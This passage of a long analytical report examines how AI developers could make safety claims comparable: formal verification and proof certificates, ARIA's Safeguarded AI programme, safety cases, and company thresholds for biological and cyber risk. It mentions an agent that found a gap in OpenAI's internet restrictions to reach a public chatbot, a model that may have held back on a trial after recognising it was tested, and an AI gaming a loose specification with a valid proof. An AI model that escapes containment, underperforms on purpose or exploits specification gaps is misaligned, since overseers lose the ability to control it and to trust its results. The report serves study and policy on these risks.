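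Engineers usually reach very low failure rates by combining components. The paper notes that two redundant components with a failure rate of 1/*n* each have a combined rate of 1/*n*², if they fail independently. Two filters that each miss one forbidden action in 316,000 would together miss one in a hundred billion, and about a million trials would be enough to test each filter. But if one in a thousand of the first filter's misses also got past the second for a shared reason, such as the same gap in their training data, the combined rate would be about three in a billion, or 300 times the limit. Testing the filters separately would not reveal this.

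Another suggestion is to verify a system for a limited period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes again. For a period of a million actions, the limit per action loosens to 10⁻⁸. A thousand such periods still add up to a billion actions, so the overall risk falls only if people use the breaks to find errors in the world model.

### What a rival could check

Dalrymple and colleagues also see guaranteed safe AI as a way to help parties coordinate when they do not trust each other. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a program that checks it needs only a few hundred lines of code. A developer could publish its specification, its world model and the proof certificate, a file that rivals could then verify with their own checkers. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, which countries ratified partly because each could verify that the others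 were not diverting nuclear activities to military purposes.

This would help in both games described earlier. In the prisoner's dilemma, breaches would be easier to detect, so a smaller fine would deter them. In the assurance game, a valid certificate gives a developer reason to believe its rival has been careful, at least about what the specification covers.

A guarantee might also reduce the cost of checking that models are safe. A company has to repeat a full set of evaluations for each new model, and the expense tempts it to cut corners. Much of the work on specifications and verification tools would only need to be done once, so later models would cost less to verify, though for frontier models this is still a prediction.

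The parties could negotiate the specification before anyone builds the system. One government might accept a 1 percent chance of a forbidden event over a billion actions, and another might insist on 0.01 percent, which would lower the limit per action to 10⁻¹³. They could bargain over that number more easily than over whether a company is "responsible".

Some of the paper's examples suit this kind of bargain because they don't require a definition of harm. A data centre could come with a proof that it enforces a legal cap on computation, and AI chips could have proven time limits or remote off switches. Two developers could agree on a computation cap even if they disagreed about which answers a chatbot should refuse.

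A certificate applies to a mathematical object, however, and the rival also needs to know that the company is running that object. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on formal verification, lists this among the programme's open problems in *Safeguarded AI* (2026). Privacy is another problem, since no company will hand its model weights to a competitor for checking. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, may help, but Ammann writes that adapting such tools to this purpose requires further work.

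### Arguing about the assumptions

Critics have mostly criticized the world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argued that proofs are about systems of symbols, so a proof about the physical world is really a proof about an approximation of it. He doubted that anyone could model the most worrying threats in enough detail.

Dalrymple and colleagues answered this kind of objection by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so an unreliable model should produce a weak guarantee rather than a false one. They added that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argued that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models.

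The argument from dangerous planning is weaker than it looks, because a model good enough for an attacker to find one working plan may be much too crude for a verifier to rule out every harmful one. The model might also exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form that no auditor could read. The reply about uncertainty is sound, but a guarantee that accounts for the uncertainty may be too weak to use. If *ε* is one in a thousand, the guarantee means almost nothing after a few thousand actions.

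Human behaviour is particularly hard to model. One proposal is that a world model could allow a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one, and that the verifier should check the system against all of them. This is plausible for a self-driving car, because a pedestrian can only move so fast, but much less plausible for a chatbot. If the model allows users to do anything with an answer, the verifier will have to reject almost any system that can teach chemistry. To avoid this, the modeller must assume that users will not do certain things, but those may be the things that a safety specification should guard against.

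Harm is difficult to define in the specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues consider two ways to do so for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Engineers could forbid advice that the model "believes" to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. They could instead use a proxy that is easier to measure, such as a list of banned instructions. But according to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, so a model trained to satisfy the proxy may still do harm.

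The authors reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of their aims. They add that engineers can sometimes specify safety for a whole system even when they cannot do so for its parts. For example, nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but engineers can specify that a car must avoid collisions. Specifying safety for the whole system helps when the harm is physical and immediate, but offers little help with a weapon that somebody builds months later using a series of ordinary-looking answers from an AI model.

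Proofs about software can also fail to cover the hardware it runs on. The paper acknowledges that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. It proposes verifying the hardware too, starting with simple components such as sensors and memory devices, and designing them so that tampering erases their secret keys.

Rivals who accept each other's proofs can therefore disagree about whether the systems are safe. Ammann expects that as proof search improves, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions. An insulin pump maker that assumes its patients never exercise could certify larger doses than one that allows for exercise, and both certificates would be valid. AI developers that chose their own world models would have the same problem as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which measure uplift from different baselines.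 But an explicit assumption is easier to challenge than a general assurance. A regulator who doubts the pump maker can measure how exercise affects blood sugar.

### What engineers can verify now

Formal verification already works for some small pieces of software. In the HACMS programme, the American defence research agency DARPA tested verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter. One component was seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Ammann reports that the components withstood sustained attacks by red teams, specialists who test a system by trying to break it. She also notes that the effort of writing proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size.

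Containment software is a promising next step because its specification is relatively easy to write. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple names a formally verified firewall as his leading candidate for a demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use point-to-point connections over the open internet instead of dedicated wires, and the firewall would protect these connections.

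Neural networks that control machines are harder to verify. Ammann writes that directly proving that a network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible, and suggests using certificates instead. One kind is a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state of the system. The number is negative wherever the system may start and positive wherever it is unsafe, and it never increases while the system runs, so the system can never become unsafe. An AI can search for such a function, and a small trusted program can check it.

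This method needs a defined set of unsafe states and a model of how the system moves between states. Engineers have neither for a frontier model that answers questions from millions of people. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came from an international meeting of AI researchers, treats verification as an area for further research. The HACMS results do not support a claim that a whole frontier model is safe.

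ARIA's own £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, has moved away from that goal. It runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027 and originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop machine learning for this purpose and moved the money to verification tools. Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and that many of the abilities the project would have developed were therefore likely to arrive without it.

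ARIA also dropped the next round of its plan to apply gatekeepers to physical systems, demonstrations that were meant to offer a safer alternative to general-purpose chat access. ARIA explained on its *Safeguarded AI* page in June 2026 that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. By then Dalrymple had become a technical adviser, and Ammann had succeeded him as director. In her May 2026 thesis, she writes that the direction also changed because a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The mathematics had not failed, but the weaker prospect of agreement is a more serious setback for coordination between developers than the loss of any one project.

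The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. In early December 2026, ARIA's updated *Safeguarded AI* page invited teams to build security software whose key properties have machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate red team attacks each finished system. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of an earlier funding round on the same subject, so it is too soon to judge the results.

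ARIA expects these teams to use AI to write proofs that would otherwise be impractical. Few people have the expertise to write machine-checked proofs, so if AI systems can do most of the work, engineers can try to verify much larger programs. The user doesn't have to trust the AI, because the checker will reject any faulty proof. Dalrymple adds that this makes proofs harder to game than ordinary software tests, since a program can pass its tests and still fail on other inputs.

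The AI can still exploit a gap in the specification. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and an AI could supply a flawless proof. Problems in pure mathematics usually come with an exact statement of what to prove, but writing that statement is most of the difficulty in AI safety. Better provers don't establish that a world model is accurate or that a company is running the model it verified. Easily produced proofs may even make things worse for a while, if people learn to trust certificates faster than they learn to audit specifications.

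### Safety cases as a weaker substitute

Where a proof is impossible, developers can offer a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each one. The evidence can include test results, expert judgement and formal proofs, so a verified component can support one branch of the argument. No program can check the whole argument, so people have to decide whether it is convincing.

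OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that safety cases for AI models will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

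The proposed case must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training aims to make the model act as its developers intend. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to repair training tasks that reward cheating and to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with a set level of such recognition that would block progress. Containment covers the sandboxes in which models run and the surrounding systems, including tamper-proof records of what each agent did. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal use or public release.

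Some of the procedures are concrete enough for an outsider with access to verify. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how they work:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws and estimates the risk independently, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.
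4. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert within a set time during training, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

Individual vetoes make it easier to stop a run than a majority vote does. If each of three reviewers has a 50 percent chance of objecting to a flawed case, and they decide independently, at least one will object 87.5 percent of the time, while a majority will object only half the time. Reviewers who work for the same company and face the same deadline are unlikely to be fully independent, so the advantage is probably smaller. OpenAI also wants auditors to have enough access to check the case. That access matters more to rivals than the vetoes do, because rivals cannot see an internal veto or know how often anyone uses it.

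In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) judged that the plan would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it, but was not sure it would be enough. He also described a recent incident in which one of OpenAI's agents found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and used it to query a public chatbot. A safety case that lists the routes to the internet cannot establish containment if the list is incomplete, even with a formal proof that every listed route is closed.

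On 18 November OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development or deployment. It said the new requirements slow its releases, which would put it at less of a disadvantage if its rivals had to meet them too. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that later that month OpenAI's leaders proposed a shared version of safety cases as part of a plan for capability limits. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed a set threshold.

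### Comparing two companies' cases

A shared requirement to write safety cases would not make the cases comparable. Two developers might each claim that a model has a less than 1 percent chance of escaping its sandbox, but one means per training run and the other means per year. If the first developer does twelve runs a year, its claim allows a yearly risk of up to 12 percent. To be comparable, the two cases would need the same main claim, covering the same event, period and stage of development. For instance, a case written under OpenAI's guidelines could not be compared directly with a rival's case for public release, because the guidelines do not extend past training.

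The companies would also need to make the same assumptions about the threat. If one assumed that the model is trying to escape and the other that it only makes mistakes, the second could reach a lower estimate of risk with weaker safeguards, just as the pump maker could certify larger doses by ignoring exercise. Companies could use different safeguards, but each should have to show how its own would perform under the same assumptions.

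Common rules for evidence matter just as much. Two red teams can both report that they found no way out of a sandbox, even if one spent a day looking and the other spent three months. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as arguing that international standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed baselines for the rigour of safeguards. A standard for red-team exercises might set a minimum number of hours and specify the testers' tools and access. It should also require companies to report failed tests and dissenting opinions, because a company that reports only its successes can seem safer than one that reports everything.

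Finally, the cases would need the same rules on when they expire. A case written for one version of a model may no longer hold after further training, and a newly discovered security hole can undermine it immediately. If one company must stop and revise its case while another may carry on until the next annual review, the stricter company loses time whenever it finds a problem, which gives it a reason not to look for them.

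Containment is probably the best place to start. OpenAI now holds that frontier training should happen without live internet access, and it enforces this with sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers. Other developers could adopt the same rule without agreeing on what counts as harmful advice. They could write it as a formal specification, verify some of the software that enforces it and test the rest under common conditions. Each company would still have to argue separately that its model is safe to release, and those arguments would remain much harder to compare.

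## Thresholds for biological risk

Companies' written thresholds are more alike for biological weapons than for any other danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the frameworks of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and reports an "emerging consensus". All six ask roughly whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them. This is the industry's own account, since the Forum is an industry association and all six companies are members.

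Developers agree on which actors to worry about, but they don't share a threshold that they could coordinate on. The six wordings leave out details that a tester would need to apply them all to the same model.

### The lower thresholds, part by part

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a lower threshold for models that help fairly unskilled or poorly equipped people. Anthropic's wording below comes from its July 2026 policy, and OpenAI's comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind's comes from its September 2025 framework, as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

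| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High") | Google DeepMind ("uplift level 1") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Baseline | None stated | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Kind of help | Significant help to create or obtain weapons and deploy them | Meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Uplift in reference scenarios |
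| Severity | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | No figure in the threshold itself | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

Despite its planned rewrite, OpenAI still used the High level for a biology model it released on 30 October 2026. Google may no longer be following its 2025 framework. Anterola and colleagues found a single level for these weapons in that framework, but Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has two separate assessments for them, one against Critical Capability Levels and one against "TCLs".

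Anthropic and OpenAI define the actor by expertise, and Google DeepMind by resources. An unemployed virologist has few resources but a great deal of expertise, so a model that helped only her could cross Google DeepMind's threshold without crossing the other two. Anterola and colleagues, however, think that Google DeepMind's phrase "low to medium resourced" implies a similar level of expertise. Labels also differ across companies, so a science graduate is a "novice" in OpenAI's framework and a "medium-skilled actor" in Microsoft's.

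OpenAI also does not state how many novices a model must enable. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the wording could mean 0.01 percent of them or all of them.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend entirely on the baseline. Suppose a novice's chance of completing some laboratory task is 2 percent with the tools of 2021, 4 percent with everything available today, and 6 percent with a new model. The model triples the chance relative to 2021 but raises it by only half relative to today, so if "significant" means a doubling, it crosses the threshold only against the 2021 baseline. As of May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023 and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to spend. Its current lower threshold includes none of these details. The Frontier Model Forum treats the right baseline as an open question,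 because a fixed year keeps the standard from shifting as ordinary tools improve but may become too rigid as other risks change.

Anthropic's threshold covers help with both creating and deploying a weapon, while OpenAI's covers only help with creating one. A model that could help someone create a weapon but not deploy it would therefore count under OpenAI's threshold but arguably not under Anthropic's.

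OpenAI's own documents set different levels of severity. The Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It repeats the wording of the High threshold almost exactly under the name "Tier 2", but the risks it covers start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and deliberately does not tie it to a legal figure.

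### The upper thresholds

The upper thresholds are meant for models that help skilled people build something worse than existing weapons, and developers differ even in how they word them. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can substitute for scarce expertise. With its help, a well-funded team of recent PhDs could develop and deploy a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to COVID-19, which would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

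A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the full engineering cycle of a regulated or new threat without human intervention. Anthropic has no equivalent of the second criterion, so a model that could produce a known, regulated agent by itself would be Critical for OpenAI but would not meet Anthropic's upper threshold, which concerns new weapons. Anterola and colleagues found no published upper threshold at Google DeepMind and no published evaluation that puts OpenAI's Critical level into practice.

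The consequences of crossing these thresholds differ even more. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at its Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to respond to its own upper threshold by extending its existing protections to more uses and giving policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats early.

Anthropic also revised its upper threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". The previous version covered models that "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In April, Anthropic had written in the report accompanying its Claude Opus 4.7 model that many models already gave significant help if the words were read literally, but that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind.

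According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to companies' terms, Anthropic considers the change a clarification rather than a substantive revision. That is hard to accept, because the new wording sets a higher bar for the model, which must now replace a specialist rather than help a team, but covers weapons that are less destructive. Anthropic may well be right that the old text described the danger badly. Still, a rival who read the policy in April would have concluded that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold, when Anthropic had concluded that they hadn't.

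### Ruling in and ruling out

A test can often rule out a dangerous ability but not confirm it. A model that fails basic questions about virology cannot teach virology to a novice, so a low score rules the ability out, provided the testers tried hard enough to get good answers. A high score does not confirm the ability, because a novice given perfect answers may still fail in the laboratory. OpenAI says in its governance framework that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

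Many frontier models now do too well on the tests for anyone to rule the ability out, but there is too little evidence about real people to confirm it. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met the High threshold, but it treated the model as High anyway. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 (a later section covers the safeguards that followed). A year later, in the Opus 4.7 report, Anthropic still wrote of its lower threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes". It has not changed the wording of that threshold since.

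When a developer is unsure whether a model is dangerous, safeguards make sense because leaving a dangerous model unprotected would do far more harm than protecting a safe one. If safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit and an unprotected dangerous model would cause a loss of 1,000, a developer should apply them whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.1 percent. No test of a few dozen people or a few hundred questions can bring the chance down that far, so waiting for proof of danger would be a mistake.

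Precaution is good policy for a single company, but rivals can't easily check how the company applies it. Each company decides when it can no longer rule an ability out, and none has published a probability at which it would act. In November 2025 Google DeepMind judged that its Gemini 3 Pro model had not reached uplift level 1, while OpenAI and Anthropic were already treating their leading models as past their own lower thresholds. Gemini may have been less useful to a novice, or Google DeepMind may have demanded stronger evidence before acting, and outsiders can't tell which from the thresholds.

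### When every model passes

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them, which makes it useless as a trigger. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and that every dangerous model and half of the harmless ones pass a knowledge test. A pass raises the chance to 33 percent, and a fail lowers it to zero. Once every harmless model passes too, a pass leaves the chance at 20 percent.

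OpenAI has acknowledged that its long written questions about biological threats, developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, have saturated. The Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical laboratory knowledge, has not. Frontier models score about 52 percent on it, compared with about 22 percent for human experts. But outperforming experts would be a poor trigger here too, because GPT-4o, a model from 2024, already scored about 30 percent. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat expert-level performance on this test as necessary but not sufficient for crossing the lower threshold.

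Scores also depend on how many questions a model refuses. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI launched on 30 October. It has the same weights as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer questions and is available only to organisations that OpenAI approves. On a test of biorisk knowledge, Rosalind refused 9.4 percent of the questions and scored 78.3 percent, while Astra refused 29.2 percent and scored 63.3 percent. A threshold of 70 percent would have flagged Rosalind but not Astra.

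OpenAI corrects for this by counting every refusal as a right answer, which gives Rosalind 85 percent, above the company's indicative level of 80 percent for High. With this correction the model passed three of the four evaluations, and OpenAI kept it at High. The correction is sensible, but a rival with a different rule for refusals would get a different score on the same test. Small differences in procedure also affect scores. On the same day, OpenAI lowered one of Astra's biology scores from 61.6 to 59.2 percent because the testers had let Astra search the web but not the models it was compared with.

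OpenAI has been adding harder tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which a model must predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments, and another in which it must invent new methods in computational biology. A model is unlikely to have memorised unpublished results. But both tests are internal to OpenAI, which calls them exploratory, so other developers can't use them to compare their models.

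### Trials with people

The most direct evidence comes from uplift trials, in which some participants have a model's help and others don't. In Anthropic's version, graders score the participants' protocols, and the company compares the two groups' average scores. It decided in advance that a ratio of 2 would signal concern. The ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, to be slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and found that it made more critical errors.

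The data are too weak to show that models gradually approached the threshold and then fell back, because the trials were small and, as Anterola and colleagues note, the ratios came without confidence intervals. For example, if each group had ten people and individual scores typically varied by a third of the average, the 95 percent interval around a ratio of 1.97 would run from about 1.5 to 2.6. Opus 4.6 may also have held back because it recognised that it was being tested.

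Even an exact ratio would be hard to interpret. If the unaided group averaged 30 points out of 100 and the aided group averaged 60, the ratio would be 2. But if a protocol needed 90 points to work, both averages would be too low for success.

Hong and co-authors avoided this problem by measuring work in a real laboratory. In their randomised trial, published in 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks, either with language models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. The main endpoint was completing the whole series, which 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet group did. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people in the AI group and five in the internet group.

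This is the best evidence so far that high test scores don't translate directly into laboratory success. But the trial had too few successes to show that the models gave no help. A rough 95 percent interval for the change in the success rate runs from a fall of about three quarters to nearly a tripling, which includes the doubling that Anthropic treats as a signal. The researchers would have needed roughly 320 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent. The models were also far weaker than those on sale by late 2026.

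RAND, an American research institute, compared biological attack plans that people made with and without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. This result applies only to the models of that time, and it does not show that they had no effect.

### Why biology has no common floor

Anterola and colleagues try to turn the companies' thresholds into a common floor, meaning a minimum threshold and measuring procedure that all developers share and each may exceed. They start from expected harm, a method the next section explains for cyberattacks. They conclude that nobody can yet specify a usable floor for biology because the measurements it would need don't exist.

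One risk model divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each. Help with planning therefore adds less as planning becomes more reliable. If planning already succeeds 90 percent of the time, perfect advice raises the overall chance by only a ninth, while raising a later stage from 1 percent to 2 percent doubles it. The later stages depend on materials and hands-on skill, which language models improve least. But an attacker who has several routes through a difficult stage needs only one of them to work. Three independent routes with a 10 percent chance each give a 27 percent chance together, so the physical barriers protect less than they seem to. Automated laboratories and specialised design software are also weakening these barriers.

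The trigger for a floor should therefore measure help at the hard stages. Anterola and colleagues look for a test that still separates models, that the wider community has validated, and that covers the whole path. None of the existing measures does all three:

| Measure | Still separates models? | Who has adopted it? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | OpenAI and Anthropic | Hands-on knowledge at one stage |
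| Long written questions on biological threats | No | OpenAI | Planning |
| TroubleshootingBench, a newer OpenAI test | Yes | OpenAI | Hands-on knowledge at two stages |
| Uplift trials | Not a benchmark | Anthropic | Nearly the whole path |

Uplift trials come closest, but Anthropic's are not standardised and outsiders can't replicate them. Biology also lacks the records that help in cybersecurity, where analysts can check their estimates against thousands of real breaches. Experts can estimate how likely a hypothetical novice is to get through each stage of a biological attack, but they can't check those estimates against real cases, because sophisticated attacks have been so rare that the base rate is effectively zero.

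Anterola and colleagues describe how a floor could work. Experts from several fields would estimate how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage, giving a range for each estimate. A computer would then simulate thousands of combinations drawn from those ranges. The floor would trigger if the overall chance of success rose by more than a fixed factor, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulations, and the increase was concentrated in the hard stages.

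Using the 90th percentile puts the burden of proof on developers. The floor triggers when more than a tenth of the simulations show a doubling, so a developer has to rule the danger out. Suppose the middle estimate is a factor of 1.4, and the experts are uncertain enough that 19 percent of the simulations exceed 2. The floor then triggers. If better data halve the spread, only about 4 percent exceed 2 (assuming a lognormal distribution), and the floor doesn't trigger. Developers would therefore have a reason to pay for good measurements, which today's thresholds don't give them. Anterola and colleagues also want the increase at the hard stages to be statistically significant, but this shifts the burden back, since a small, noisy study will rarely find anything significant.

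Supplying the missing numbers would require a standard procedure for questioning experts. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is developing one for the EU's AI Act. Expert opinion alone would be weak support for a rule that could delay a model's release. Larger trials using Hong's design, with one fixed baseline and results for every stage, could at least tie the laboratory estimates to observed data. But a trial of 640 people is slow and expensive, and developers may release several models before its results are available. No single company has much reason to pay for evidence that all its rivals would use, so a shared fund or a government would be a more natural sponsor.

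In the meantime, developers could agree to treat every frontier model as past the lower threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic already come close to doing this. Such an agreement would end the argument over which company's test counts, and would commit Google DeepMind to safeguards that its own assessment of Gemini 3 Pro did not require. It would not cover smaller models that reach the same ability a year or two later. Nor would it establish when a model has reached the upper threshold, where the consequences are worst and the companies' definitions differ most.

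## A common test for cyber risk

Security testers routinely rehearse cyberattacks, whereas nobody can safely rehearse a biological attack to see how much a model helps. The testers build a simulated network, give the model a goal and count how often it succeeds. Anterola and colleagues could therefore go further than they could in biology and propose a specific trigger for safeguards. Every developer would add them once its model could complete, even occasionally, a simulated attack designed by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

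### Wordings that differ in kind

OpenAI defines its two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, by what a model can do. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at a larger scale. It can do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

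Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a single cyber threshold, defined by an outcome. A model reaches it by providing enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's, for instance if Google DeepMind expected few attackers to get access to the model.

Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold when Anterola and colleagues read it. Version 2.2 had listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but left both the threshold and the safeguards undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026, although the company still tests for it. It is unconfirmed whether version 3.4, which took effect twelve days before the date on the paper, restored the category. Anthropic sorts cyber risks into tiers in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, but *Toward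 Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't explicitly link the tiers to thresholds. A rival therefore can't tell from the tiers when Anthropic would have to act.

The thresholds also differ in smaller ways that matter. Amazon's concerns a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, and uses other public research and tools as the baseline. OpenAI gives a baseline for biology but not for cyberattacks. G42's threshold covers attacks on "unsecured or secured targets", so a model that could break into only badly protected networks might cross it, even if it couldn't automate the attacks on hardened targets that OpenAI describes.

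Anterola and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same danger, which makes a common floor feasible at that level. They found nothing at Google DeepMind or Anthropic that corresponds to OpenAI's Critical threshold.

### From attacks to dollars

To compare a threshold about abilities with one about outcomes, Anterola and colleagues convert both into expected harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended this unit in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). The procedure comes from *A methodology for quantitative AI risk modeling* (2025), by Murray and co-authors, which starts with specific attack scenarios and ends with an estimate of total risk. For each kind of attack,

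expected harm per year = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm per success. The harm that AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it.

One example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The paper assumes that large companies face 50,000 attempts a year and that half succeed, costing $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. It then assumes that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add 5,000 attempts and that 60 percent of these would succeed. The added harm would be 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Across ten kinds of attack, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year.

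Anterola and colleagues guessed most of these inputs, as they acknowledge. The main exception is the world's total annual loss from cybercrime, $500 billion, which they take from a 2026 survey of earlier estimates. That survey, by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, gives a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divided the total among the ten kinds of attack by choosing numbers of attempts, success rates and losses that would add up to it. They also guessed how many attempts AI would add.

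The 60 percent success rate comes from AISI's simulated attack, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 runs. The simulated company had no defenders, so the rate is probably too high for real companies. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the success rate by multiplying guesses for each stage of an attack, and get 8.4 percent. At that rate, the added harm in the ransomware example would be about $1.7 billion instead of $12 billion. They leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. They also assume that AI doesn't help defenders. If defensive AI cancelled three quarters of the added harm from phishing and other simple attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

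Harm also depends on who can use the model, so the paper multiplies the result for public access by a release factor:

| Who can use the model | Release factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the developer's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with misuse filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
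| The developer's own staff | Near 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The release factors are also guesses. The table gives a range where the factor depends on the attacker. For example, an amateur rarely gets through a customer check, but a government's hackers can pose as a legitimate company.

Anterola and colleagues compare the results with $1 billion, a figure from California's definition of catastrophic risk. The total would stay below that figure only if safeguards cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. Vetted access seems to achieve this, but only because the paper sets the factor for ransomware gangs and similar groups at 0.009. At 0.05, the total would exceed $1 billion. The comparison is also loose, because the law's definition is based on damage from a single incident, while most of the paper's total comes from a very large number of small frauds.

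The bigger problem is that the calculation doesn't support the trigger. For a model that never completes the simulated attack, the paper's estimate is still $49.9 billion, about fifty times the $1 billion reference, and nearly all of it comes from phishing and other simple crimes. If the estimate is right, a floor at the first completion comes much too late. If it is too rough to show that, it is also too rough to justify a floor anywhere else. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures. The calculation is more useful for showing what an auditor would have to measure, such as how often criminals get past customer checks or evade monitoring.

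### The trigger

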